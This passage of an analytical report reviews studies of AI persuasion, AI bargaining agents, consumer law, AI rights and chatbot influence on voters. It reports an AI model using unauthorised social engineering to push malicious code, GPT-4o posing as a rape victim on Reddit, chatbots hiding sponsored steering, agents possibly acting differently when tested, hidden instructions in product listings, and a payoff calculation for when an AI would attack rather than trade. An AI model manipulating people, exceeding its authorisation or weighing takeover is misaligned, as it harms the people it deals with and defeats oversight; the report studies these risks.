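The researchers also tried post-training models for persuasion. Training them to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect. Having a second model choose among draft replies worked much better. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older of the two GPT-4o versions. The model that picked the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the full system needed much more than a laptop. This weakens the worry, prompted by the result, that anyone could build a strong persuader cheaply.

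Instructions also made a difference. Telling models to use facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Two well-known techniques did worse than telling models to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which presents a proposal in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal stories.

The more persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. An AI fact-checker, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers on a sample, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

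Models seem to make false claims as a side effect of making so many claims, and the false ones don't appear to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for many facts may run out of reliable ones and use weaker ones instead.

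Listeners do little to discourage false claims. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A developer who trained a system only on how much it persuaded people would therefore barely reward it for accuracy.

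Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training in the 2025 study would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Such a system would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

### How long the effects last

Most of these figures measure opinions a few minutes after a conversation. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

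In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked with debaters, canvassers, laypeople and AI systems, and 2,782 of them rated the policy proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5.

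Most of the shift seems to fade within weeks, but a small part lasts. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained after ten months, whereas practically none would have if people had kept losing 60% of the remaining effect every month. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies that used different models.

The part of the effect that lasted is some evidence against the objection that participants only said what researchers wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for most of a year. But 1.9 points on a 100-point scale is a small change, and many people would probably shift more after reading a newspaper for a week.

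A system that talks with someone regularly might keep renewing the effect. Suppose that a conversation each month adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The shift just after each conversation would level off at

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

Nobody has run an experiment on how an AI's persuasiveness changes over repeated conversations on the same subject. The tenth conversation could easily persuade a person less than the first because she has heard the arguments before, or more because she has come to trust the system.

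### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether people would give away money, not just agree with a statement. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so they knew the cause well.

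Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per participant and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and donors gave larger amounts. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Frontier models spent about seven minutes urging each person to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Signing took some effort and meant giving up some privacy, because people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The AI raised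 the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

These effects are at least as large as many that other researchers have measured for face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the settings differ a lot. The AI had much less success with a more tedious request. In the first experiment, people could click up to 100 times to raise more money for the organisation behind the petition, and the AI got only 2.3 extra clicks per person. That increase came partly from the child poverty petition and was not statistically significant without it.

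The approaches that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because the 15 data points in the first experiment are consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

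The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the techniques raised signatures the most, by 23.7 points. The AI also changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but its extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Much of its effect came from getting sympathetic people to act, which a good canvasser also does and which need not involve changing beliefs.

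The AI's lead over human experts in changing opinions may depend on making many claims, but its effect on signatures doesn't seem to. A limit on how much people can read therefore wouldn't necessarily limit the AI's ability to get them to act.

### What the experiments leave out

All these studies paid people to talk. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants volunteer their attention to long, information-dense conversations, while a real canvasser has to keep people from shutting the door. One campaign used chatbots to text voters in 2026, and only 1.7% replied. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive.

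The objection holds for campaigns and strangers, but it is weaker for assistants that people already use every day. Someone who asks a chatbot about her pension will probably read the answer. The experiments can't show how far such a system could change her mind on a matter she cares about, when she has time to check what it says and friends to ask.

The participants and persuaders were also strangers. Much human persuasion happens between people who know each other, and a doctor or a close friend might well outdo the AI. The comparison covers debaters, canvassers and laypeople, so it is weak evidence about the best negotiators or politicians. No one in these studies had to make a decision as important as buying a house or having an operation.

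Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, makes a related complaint about the donation result, which is that gifts of fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about larger ones. Many people will give away 50 pence from a bonus they have just received, but they might be much harder to persuade if the money came out of their rent.

### How much headroom is left

A task's headroom is how far it is possible to outperform the best humans at it. Noughts and crosses has none, because two careful children will always draw, while chess turned out to have a lot. In 2022, the researcher Katja Grace questioned how much headroom the tasks that matter most for AI risk have. If persuasion is more like noughts and crosses than chess, even an extremely capable system couldn't be much more persuasive than a good salesperson.

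In two essays for Forethought, a research organisation, Linch proposes four tiers of persuasive ability. The lowest is the median human, and the second is the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales. The third is the human peak, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person or Zhou Enlai conducting diplomacy. The fourth, superhuman persuasion, would be meaningfully better than the human peak on several important dimensions. Linch stresses in the December essay that it wouldn't require hypnosis or magic words.

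In October, Linch rated current systems between the median human and the median professional in overall persuasiveness, giving more weight to their modest real-world effects than to experimental results. The December essay gives that rating only to real-world performance and rates laboratory performance one tier higher. One reason for the lower real-world rating is that people in persuasion-heavy jobs have adopted AI at about the same rate as other office workers, and much less than software engineers. This is reasonable evidence, though slow adoption could also be due to law, habit or fear of embarrassment.

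In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. They think human performance at this is already close to the limit, and they criticise persuasion tests in which the subjects have little or nothing at stake.

None of the experiments with debaters, canvassers or petitions refutes this prediction. People who sign a petition they already support are not acting against their interest, and people often give to charity without any persuasion. The experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which advisers with hidden goals steered people towards worse options, comes closest to a counterexample.

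But the prediction also covers less than it seems to, because people often act against their interest without realising it, and then no one has to overcome their resistance. A saver who moves her pension to a worse fund on an adviser's recommendation believes she is looking after herself.

Like Barnes, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks evolution has made people hard to fool. He argues more broadly in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that it equipped them to check whether a claim is plausible and whether its source deserves trust, so propaganda and advertising usually achieve little. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) likewise find a lack of empirical support for the popular idea that trivial stimuli easily sway voters.

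The persuasion experiments partly fit this view. Most of the effect faded, and the AI got its signatures mainly from people who already agreed. Other results count against it. Participants couldn't tell false claims from true ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people check content well, and the estimated effect of the most persuasive AI was largest among people who had disagreed at the start. Mercier could reply that people check more carefully when they have something to lose. That seems plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

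The known ways of making AI more persuasive also have diminishing returns. In the published version of *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues report an average effect of 10.6 points for frontier models in 2025 and estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power would add 1.59 points. Doubling the effect this way would take about 6.7 tenfold increases (10.6/1.59), or nearly five million times as much computing power.

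Adding more claims has a similar problem. Going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4.2 points. Because the relationship is logarithmic, another 4.2 points would require tripling the number of claims again, to about 114. Six AI messages of 294 words come to about 1,760 words, which take about seven minutes to read at a typical 240 words a minute. Three times as many words would take more than 20 minutes, and the reader would probably give up.

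These calculations show that longer messages and larger models probably won't make AI far more persuasive, but other methods might. The 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o came from post-training, and companies could in principle train their models on how real users respond over months.

Laboratory studies may also understate what current models can do, because researchers usually can't let them lie about who they are. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o involving r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Ratings by OpenAI's contractors placed the model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran the model on the forum itself, it reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. Its accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others.

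Linch calls the Zurich study unethical but more realistic, since people who want to manipulate others with AI will lie too. This is a good reason to distrust reassuring laboratory results. However, the two percentiles measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the lies increased persuasion. The 98th percentile is also within the human range, since about one user in fifty did better.

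In the December essay, Linch uses "persuasion" to include many methods that have little to do with winning arguments, such as building relationships, changing what people pay attention to, and convincing each member of a group that the others have already agreed. A general who believes that all the other generals support a coup may join it without changing his mind about anything else. These methods could give AI much more room to outperform humans than a 14-minute debate does, but researchers have hardly measured them.

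At least one incident suggests that models will try some of these methods without being told to. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering, without authorisation, to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model was willing to manipulate a real person to finish a task, though we can infer little about its skill from one attempt.

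AI may already be close to the limit of how persuasive a short written argument can be. There is too little evidence to say with much confidence whether the same is true of persuasion through long relationships, deception or group pressure. People also disagree about timing. Altman expected superhuman persuasion to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence, but Linch, who worries about superhuman persuasion more than most, now thinks it somewhat less likely to come before AI research is fully automated.

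## What a capability gap does to markets

Most of the persuasion experiments ended with someone agreeing a little more with a statement, whereas influence in a market ends with someone paying. People's freedom to refuse to pay is the safeguard that the other market safeguards build on.

### The freedom to refuse

Suppose a used bicycle is worth *v* to a buyer, the seller would sell it for any price above *c*, and they agree on a price *p*. The buyer gains *v* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *c*. If *v* is $80 and *c* is $30, both are better off at any price in between. A buyer who bargains badly might pay $75 when she could have paid $50, but she still gains $5. She won't knowingly pay more than $80, however skilled the seller is.

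That ceiling depends on her own estimate of *v*. If the seller convinces her that the bicycle is worth $120 to her, she may pay $110 and end up $30 worse off. When both people gain from a trade, a high price only moves money from one to the other. But she would have refused this deal on reflection, and such deals undermine the usual argument for leaving people free to trade, which is that nobody agrees to something that makes them worse off.

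Competition lowers the most a buyer will pay. If a nearby shop sells the same bicycle for $50, the buyer won't pay more than $50, however persuasive the seller is. Most shops also charge everyone the same price, so bargaining skill makes no difference to someone buying milk. Bargaining skill matters for used goods, houses, salaries and business supplies, where prices vary from deal to deal or the goods are hard to compare.

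AI agents could extend bargaining to many more purchases, because having an agent haggle costs almost nothing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers.

### Unequal agents in one market

Project Deal, Anthropic's office market, is the closest thing so far to a field test of a bargaining gap. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking back with the people they represented.

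Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two runs, including the one whose deals counted, every agent used the stronger model, Opus. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the weaker model, Haiku. Participants didn't learn which run counted, or how the runs differed, until they had answered a survey.

The real run produced 186 deals among 69 people, worth just over $4,000 in total, so the average participant bought 2.7 things and sold 2.7. The price differences mentioned earlier ($2.68 for sellers and $2.45 for buyers) come from all 782 deals in the four runs. At those differences, having the weaker agent would have cost the average participant about 2.7 × ($2.68 + $2.45), or $14, in a market where the average person spent just under $60. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

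The agents chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have found keener buyers rather than bargained better with the same ones. This matters little to the owner, but it affects how to interpret the extra $5.55 that Opus sellers got, on average, from Haiku buyers compared with Opus buyers. That difference is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of a given item, so much of it probably reflects differences in the items sold.

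Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06, almost exactly the midpoint. Ratings of unfairness in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, so participants' rankings of the runs are more informative. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they saw what they would have bought and sold in each, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

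This is less alarming than it sounds, because someone who prefers the things she got from the weaker agent may be better off, and people clearing out their cupboards may not care about $3. But most participants showed little sign of noticing a disadvantage, even though they could compare their results side by side, which real customers almost never can.

One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He would presumably have refused if anyone had asked. Nobody manipulated him, but he lost the freedom to refuse because his agent decided for him while knowing very little about him. Asking owners to confirm each purchase would fix this, though it would also remove some of the convenience.

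Good instructions may not make up for a weak model. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't get significantly better prices. For Project Swap, a later market in books, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

### Whether the more capable agent wins

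In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), nine models bargained over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents had the retail price. The buyer's agent also had its user's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Stronger models generally got larger discounts when buying and gave smaller ones when selling.

The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Anthropic found almost equal effects on the two sides, so this difference may not hold generally. If it does, shops would gain more from a better agent than shoppers would.

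Some buyers' agents also went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents accepted less than the wholesale cost. Buyers' agents with large budgets settled too readily and got significantly smaller discounts than those with smaller budgets on the same products. Telling an agent that it may spend up to $1,000 could therefore cost its user money even if the seller never learns the figure.

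Liang and Xu's study helps distinguish unfavorable prices from deals that lose money for one party. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained 9,840 times over a supply contract, with only the buyer knowing how strong demand for the product was. The weakest group of models accepted money-losing contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best models.

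An agent therefore needed only moderate capability to avoid nearly all the deals that a firm would refuse on reflection, and a simple program that checked the profit before signing could avoid them too. But Liang and Xu gave the agents formulas for what any contract was worth, while the agent that bought the snowboard had no formula for what its owner wanted.

The split of the gains followed capability less closely. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2% when the seller was GPT-5.2 in both cases. When models from different companies traded, a model's habits could matter more than its capability. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other companies' best models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%.

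Instructions also mattered here. Liang and Xu told each agent how much less a deal was worth to it if it came a round later, and these patience settings accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's results, because telling an agent to be aggressive mostly changes its manner, while telling it that a later deal is worth almost as much changes what it should accept.

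Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) dissent in *LLM Rationalis?*, concluding that better models don't negotiate better. They used a house sale in which the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The typical human pair settled at $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain from the sale, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano settled at $228,500, closer to the human result.

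All four models in that study were small, and each bargained only with a copy of itself, so the study can't show what happens when a strong agent meets a weak one. Zhu and Liang both tested such pairings and found that the stronger model had an advantage when both models came from the same company. Together, the studies suggest that a large enough gap usually costs the weaker side money, but that a model's general reputation is a poor predictor of how well it will bargain.

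### Reputation and products that look better than they are

Reputation works slowly when customers take a long time to find out that they got a bad deal. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that profits from this delay.

The platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price. A good product is worth 1 to her and a bad one is worth 0, but she learns a product's quality only by using it. Using a bad product eventually produces bad news, which arrives at a rate γ. Some bad products start out "glossy", however, and produce no bad news until the gloss wears off, which happens at a rate ρ and so takes 1/ρ on average. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of mobile games that attract players with sophisticated graphics and early wins, then earn money from in-game purchases.

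The user knows that some products are glossy and updates her beliefs correctly. Her only mistake is not realising that the platform has learned from people like her which products will seem glossy to her, so she infers nothing from what it chooses to offer.

Suppose that 50 of every 100 products are good, 25 are bad and glossy, and 25 are bad without gloss. Before it has any data, the platform can't tell them apart either, and the user is right to think that a new product has a 50% chance of being good. Once it can recognise gloss, it has two options:

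- It can offer a product without gloss, which is good with probability 50/75, or two thirds. If the product is good, the user will keep buying it. If not, bad news will soon end the sales.
- It can offer a glossy product, which is certainly bad but won't disappoint her until the gloss wears off.

If gloss lasts only days, the platform earns more from products without it. It steers the user to products that are good two thirds of the time instead of half, and both gain. If gloss lasts for years, the platform earns more from glossy products. As time passes without bad news, the user's belief that the product is good rises from 50% towards 67%, so she is willing to pay more and more for something worth nothing to her.

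Acemoglu and colleagues prove in general that the platform's data raises both its profit and the user's expected welfare when gloss is short-lived enough, but raises profit and lowers the user's welfare when gloss lasts long enough. In the second case, a wider range of products hurts the user more, because the platform is more likely to find a profitable glossy one. In the example, each product has a 25% chance of being glossy, so with ten products there is a 94% chance that at least one is.

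This suggests that platforms with a lot of data will serve people well when they buy things they can judge within hours, such as restaurant meals. The danger is greater with a pension fund or a college course, where buyers may not be disappointed until years later. Reviews may not help much with these, because customers write them while they are still satisfied.

The model leaves out some things that would help the user. It has only one platform, so she can't go to a rival. For simplicity, it assumes that the data doesn't directly show whether a product without gloss is good, although Brookings' *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a plain-language summary, points out that big data also helps platforms estimate quality. The model also assumes that the platform recognises gloss perfectly, but the main results hold without this.

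The result depends on the user's mistake about the platform, much as the prosecutor's largest gains depended on the judge believing he was neutral. If the user assumed manipulation whenever the platform offered anything other than the product she already thought best, the platform couldn't use its data against her, but it also couldn't use the data to guide her to something better.

A more capable system could widen the gap by recognising gloss with less data about each person, and by helping to design products that stay glossy for longer. The model covers only the first of these.

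### Disclosure and hidden steering

Disclosure rules are meant to correct mistakes like this user's by making clear whose interests a seller or adviser serves. In a 2026 experiment, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro tested how well a label corrects such mistakes when the seller can hold a conversation. About 2,000 people chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored" books to promote.

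When the search page gave sponsored books better placement, 22% of people chose one, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade them to, 61% did. Most people didn't notice any steering, and when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer than one in ten detected it. Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect.

The label's failure is the most worrying part because advertising law relies mostly on labels. People who see a label learn that someone paid for a recommendation, but not how the payment changed the conversation, such as which books the chatbot left out or what faults it found with the others. People using a search page can at least see the other results.

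The harm in this experiment was small, though, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. Those books were on average as good as the rest, so people with no strong preference lost little by taking a suggestion. The result shows that a chatbot can shift many purchases between similar products, but not that it could sell people books they would dislike. The study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, whose advisers promoted inferior options, is better evidence of that danger.

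Sellers also compete hardest when their products are similar. If most shoppers ask a chatbot what to buy, a publisher with a slightly better book might do worse than one that pays the chatbot's owner. Publishers would then have less reason to publish better books and more reason to bid for recommendations.

Capable AI could also weaken competition through pricing. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that fairly simple pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Each learned not to undercut the others, because a price cut would provoke a price war. Buyers could compare every offer from such sellers and still not find a competitive price.

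### Contract and consumer law

English and American courts generally consider how people reached a deal, not whether the price was fair. They may undo a contract that one party obtained through lies, threats or the abuse of a relationship of trust, and American courts sometimes refuse to enforce shockingly one-sided terms. These rules don't help someone whose agent simply bargained worse. They usually wouldn't help someone who bought a product that looks better than it is either, as long as the seller told no lies and had no duty to say more.

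Anthropic writes that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Few rules have been written with such models in mind, but older law already addresses some of the issues. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The owner of a weak agent therefore can't easily escape a bad deal by saying she never saw it.

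Consumer law gives buyers more protection. A European Union directive of 2005 bans unfair practices that materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, whom the law takes to be reasonably well informed, observant and careful. This standard suits advertisements that everyone sees, but it is a poor fit for a system that writes a different message for each customer, because a message that would not persuade the average person might work very well on the one who receives it. The directive has a separate test for groups who are especially vulnerable, for example because of age or credulity, but a person can have a weak point without belonging to any such group.

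EU consumers can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This is a good defence against pressure and haste, since the buyer can reconsider after the conversation has ended. Its value against gloss depends on how long the gloss lasts. In the model, the chance that it wears off within *t* days is

1 − e^(−ρt).

If gloss lasts a week on average, there is an 86% chance that it wears off within 14 days. If it lasts a year on average, the chance is only about 4%.

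Enforcement might become harder, because a firm with a very capable system could find practices that stay just inside the rules, and customers won't complain about harms they don't notice. It might also become easier, because a chatbot, unlike a door-to-door salesman, can leave a complete transcript. A regulator with the power to demand transcripts, and its own AI to read them, could find patterns across a million conversations that no single customer could see.

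Some harms may have no single culprit. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. If a hundred agents from five companies together push up the rent on a flat, the tenant may find that each agent followed its own company's rules.

### A capable agent for every buyer

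If sellers' AI systems are too clever for people, people can use AI systems of their own, which is a good reply to most of these worries. An agent can read all the terms, compare hundreds of offers and wait for weeks. A buyer with that much choice hardly needs to bargain, so agents might make competition stronger than it has ever been. Liang and Xu's results suggest that even a mid-range agent would avoid nearly all money-losing deals if it knew what each deal was worth to its user.

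But people would have to choose good agents, and they seem bad at recognising them. The employees in Project Deal overlooked average differences of about 20% of a typical item's price. A firm couldn't have learned from general capability rankings that Qwen's best model does poorly when selling to rival models.

Independent testers could judge an agent much better than individual customers could. They could send it through the same market a thousand times, with different models on the other side, much as Anthropic did with its book market. Nobody can do that with a human estate agent. Such tests would measure prices well, but they would measure less well whether an agent buys what its user really wants, because that differs from person to person. An agent might also behave better if it could tell it was being tested.

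Who pays for the agent is a harder problem. In Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like theirs. Many other people would probably prefer a free one, and a shop or advertiser would be happy to pay for it. The shop or advertiser would then have a reason to make the agent steer people toward its products, as the chatbot steered people to sponsored books.

At the end of 2012, Britain banned investment firms from paying commissions to financial advisers, because commissions gave advisers a reason to recommend the wrong products. Clients then had to pay fees directly, and many people with modest savings went without advice. AI agents should cost far less than human advisers, so a similar ban for them might exclude fewer people. But the best agents would probably still cost more than the cheapest, and the people with the most at stake in a deal would be the most willing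 to pay for them.

Even if everyone had an excellent agent, much of the spending on agents could cancel out. Anthropic estimates that if buyer and seller both upgrade to the stronger model, the price rises by only $0.23 ($2.68 − $2.45). Each side would pay up to about $2.50 per deal to avoid having the weaker agent, and most of that money could go to the AI company that serves them both.

The upgrades wouldn't be a complete waste, because better agents also find more and better deals. Before counting losses from delay, the best models in Liang and Xu's study achieved 98.9% of the possible gains from trade, and the weakest achieved 91.0%.

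Agents can also be manipulated. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small office shop, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Newer models are probably harder to fool this way, but sellers would still have a strong incentive to look for weaknesses in buyers' agents, for example by hiding instructions in a product listing. A trick that works on one copy of a model will often work on all of them, whereas human buyers' weaknesses vary from person to person.

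A buyer's AI agent protects her best on price. It can check whether a bicycle costs less elsewhere, but it mostly has to accept what she wants. If a seller has persuaded her that she needs the bicycle, a loyal agent may just get her a good price on something she would have refused on reflection. An agent that questioned her wishes might protect her from this, but it would need her trust, and it could then use that trust to steer her itself.

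### Trade with AI systems themselves

So far, a person or company has been responsible for every AI system in the market. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people would be safer if the law let AI systems that pursue their own goals make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

The argument starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and AI systems would both be better off at peace, but each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. People can switch off or retrain an AI system whose goals they dislike. A system without rights has nothing to lose by resisting, and people who expect it to resist have more reason to act first. Trade gives both sides something to lose. If a system can earn money, keep it and rely on courts to enforce its contracts, trading peacefully may be worth more to it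 than a risky attempt to take control. The deals can start small and grow as each side sees that the other keeps its word.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what a very large gap does to this argument. Suppose trade with people is worth 1 unit a year to an AI system, and it values each year's gains at 95% of the previous year's. Peace is then worth

1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20 units.

Suppose an AI system would gain 20 units from trade. A successful attack would bring it 100 units, and any attack uses up 10, so an attack with a probability *q* of success is worth 100*q* − 10. This is more than 20 only if *q* exceeds 30%. The system therefore has good reason to trade if it would probably lose, but not if it is confident of winning.

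A larger gap raises *q*, and it may also shrink the gains from trade if AI systems come to need human labour less. If trade were worth only 0.2 units a year, peace would be worth 4 units, and an AI system would expect to do better by attacking whenever *q* was above 14%. This threshold applies to a system that cares only about what it can get. A system that valued keeping its promises, or feared how other AI systems would respond if it broke them, might stay peaceful at much higher values of *q*.

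Salib and Goldstein can answer part of this with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or repair 10 machines in an hour, while a person can write one report or repair one machine. In the time the system takes to repair one machine, it could write 10 reports. It therefore gains by giving a person 5 reports in exchange for the repair. The person gains too, because they could have written only one report in the time the repair took them.

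Comparative advantage explains why two sides can gain more by trading than by leaving each other alone. It doesn't address whether one side could gain more by taking what the other has, an option that a very large capability gap makes attractive. It also doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, particularly if running another copy of an AI system became cheaper than feeding a person.

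People often compare the future relationship between AI and humans to the one between humans and ants, who don't trade. Katja Grace replied in 2023 that the main obstacle to trading with ants is communication. Ants could do useful work in small spaces if anyone could explain the task and the reward to them, and AI systems will have no trouble talking to people. This is a good reason to think trade could survive quite a large capability gap. But easy communication also makes persuasion easy, which helps a much more capable trading partner get people to sign contracts they later regret.

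Contract rights might therefore keep the peace while people lose most of their wealth. If people signed lawful deals with AI systems that together cost them 3% of their wealth each year, net of everything they gained, after 50 years they would have 0.97^50, or about 22%, of what they started with. The AI systems would have had little reason to attack throughout, since they were profiting from trade. The courts would also have had little reason to intervene, unless the law had changed to consider what people understood when they signed.

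## What a capability gap does to democratic decisions

If AI systems drained people's wealth through lawful contracts, people could still vote for a government that would change the law. That remedy depends on elections and officials working as they should, and a capability gap could weaken both. AI systems could slightly shift the opinions of many voters, strongly influence a few officials, or do so much of society's work that governments no longer need their citizens' cooperation.

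### Moving many voters a little

Many voters can be mistaken without changing the result of an election. Suppose 10 million people choose between two parties, and 2 million misjudge which would serve them better. If a million err in each direction, the mistakes cancel out. But if someone persuades 1% of all voters to switch from one party to the other, the margin changes by 200,000 votes, or 2 percentage points. That is enough to decide a close race, even if the vote is free and the count is honest.

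The best-known evidence that chatbots can sway voters comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they had voters chat with an AI that argued for one of the leading candidates. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and the conversations lasted about six minutes.

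Likely Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris AI chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that this was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, and the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points. The American shifts were probably smaller because voters had already heard most of what there was to say about Trump and Harris.

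A shift of a few points on this scale is likely to change someone's vote only if they start near the middle. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 still strongly prefers the same candidate.

David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that the bots persuaded voters by making many factual claims for their side. The most persuasive chatbots in the British studies did the same. In all three countries, the bots that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims, although the researchers had told every bot to be truthful. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) worry that AI persuasion can exploit such imbalances in models' knowledge.

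The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

People mostly use chatbots for their own purposes, such as planning a trip or writing an email. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a company could sway users during such use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it.

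The researchers then divided 3,160 of these voters at random. For eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

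Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion moved opinions by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, while the open conversation moved them by 21 points.

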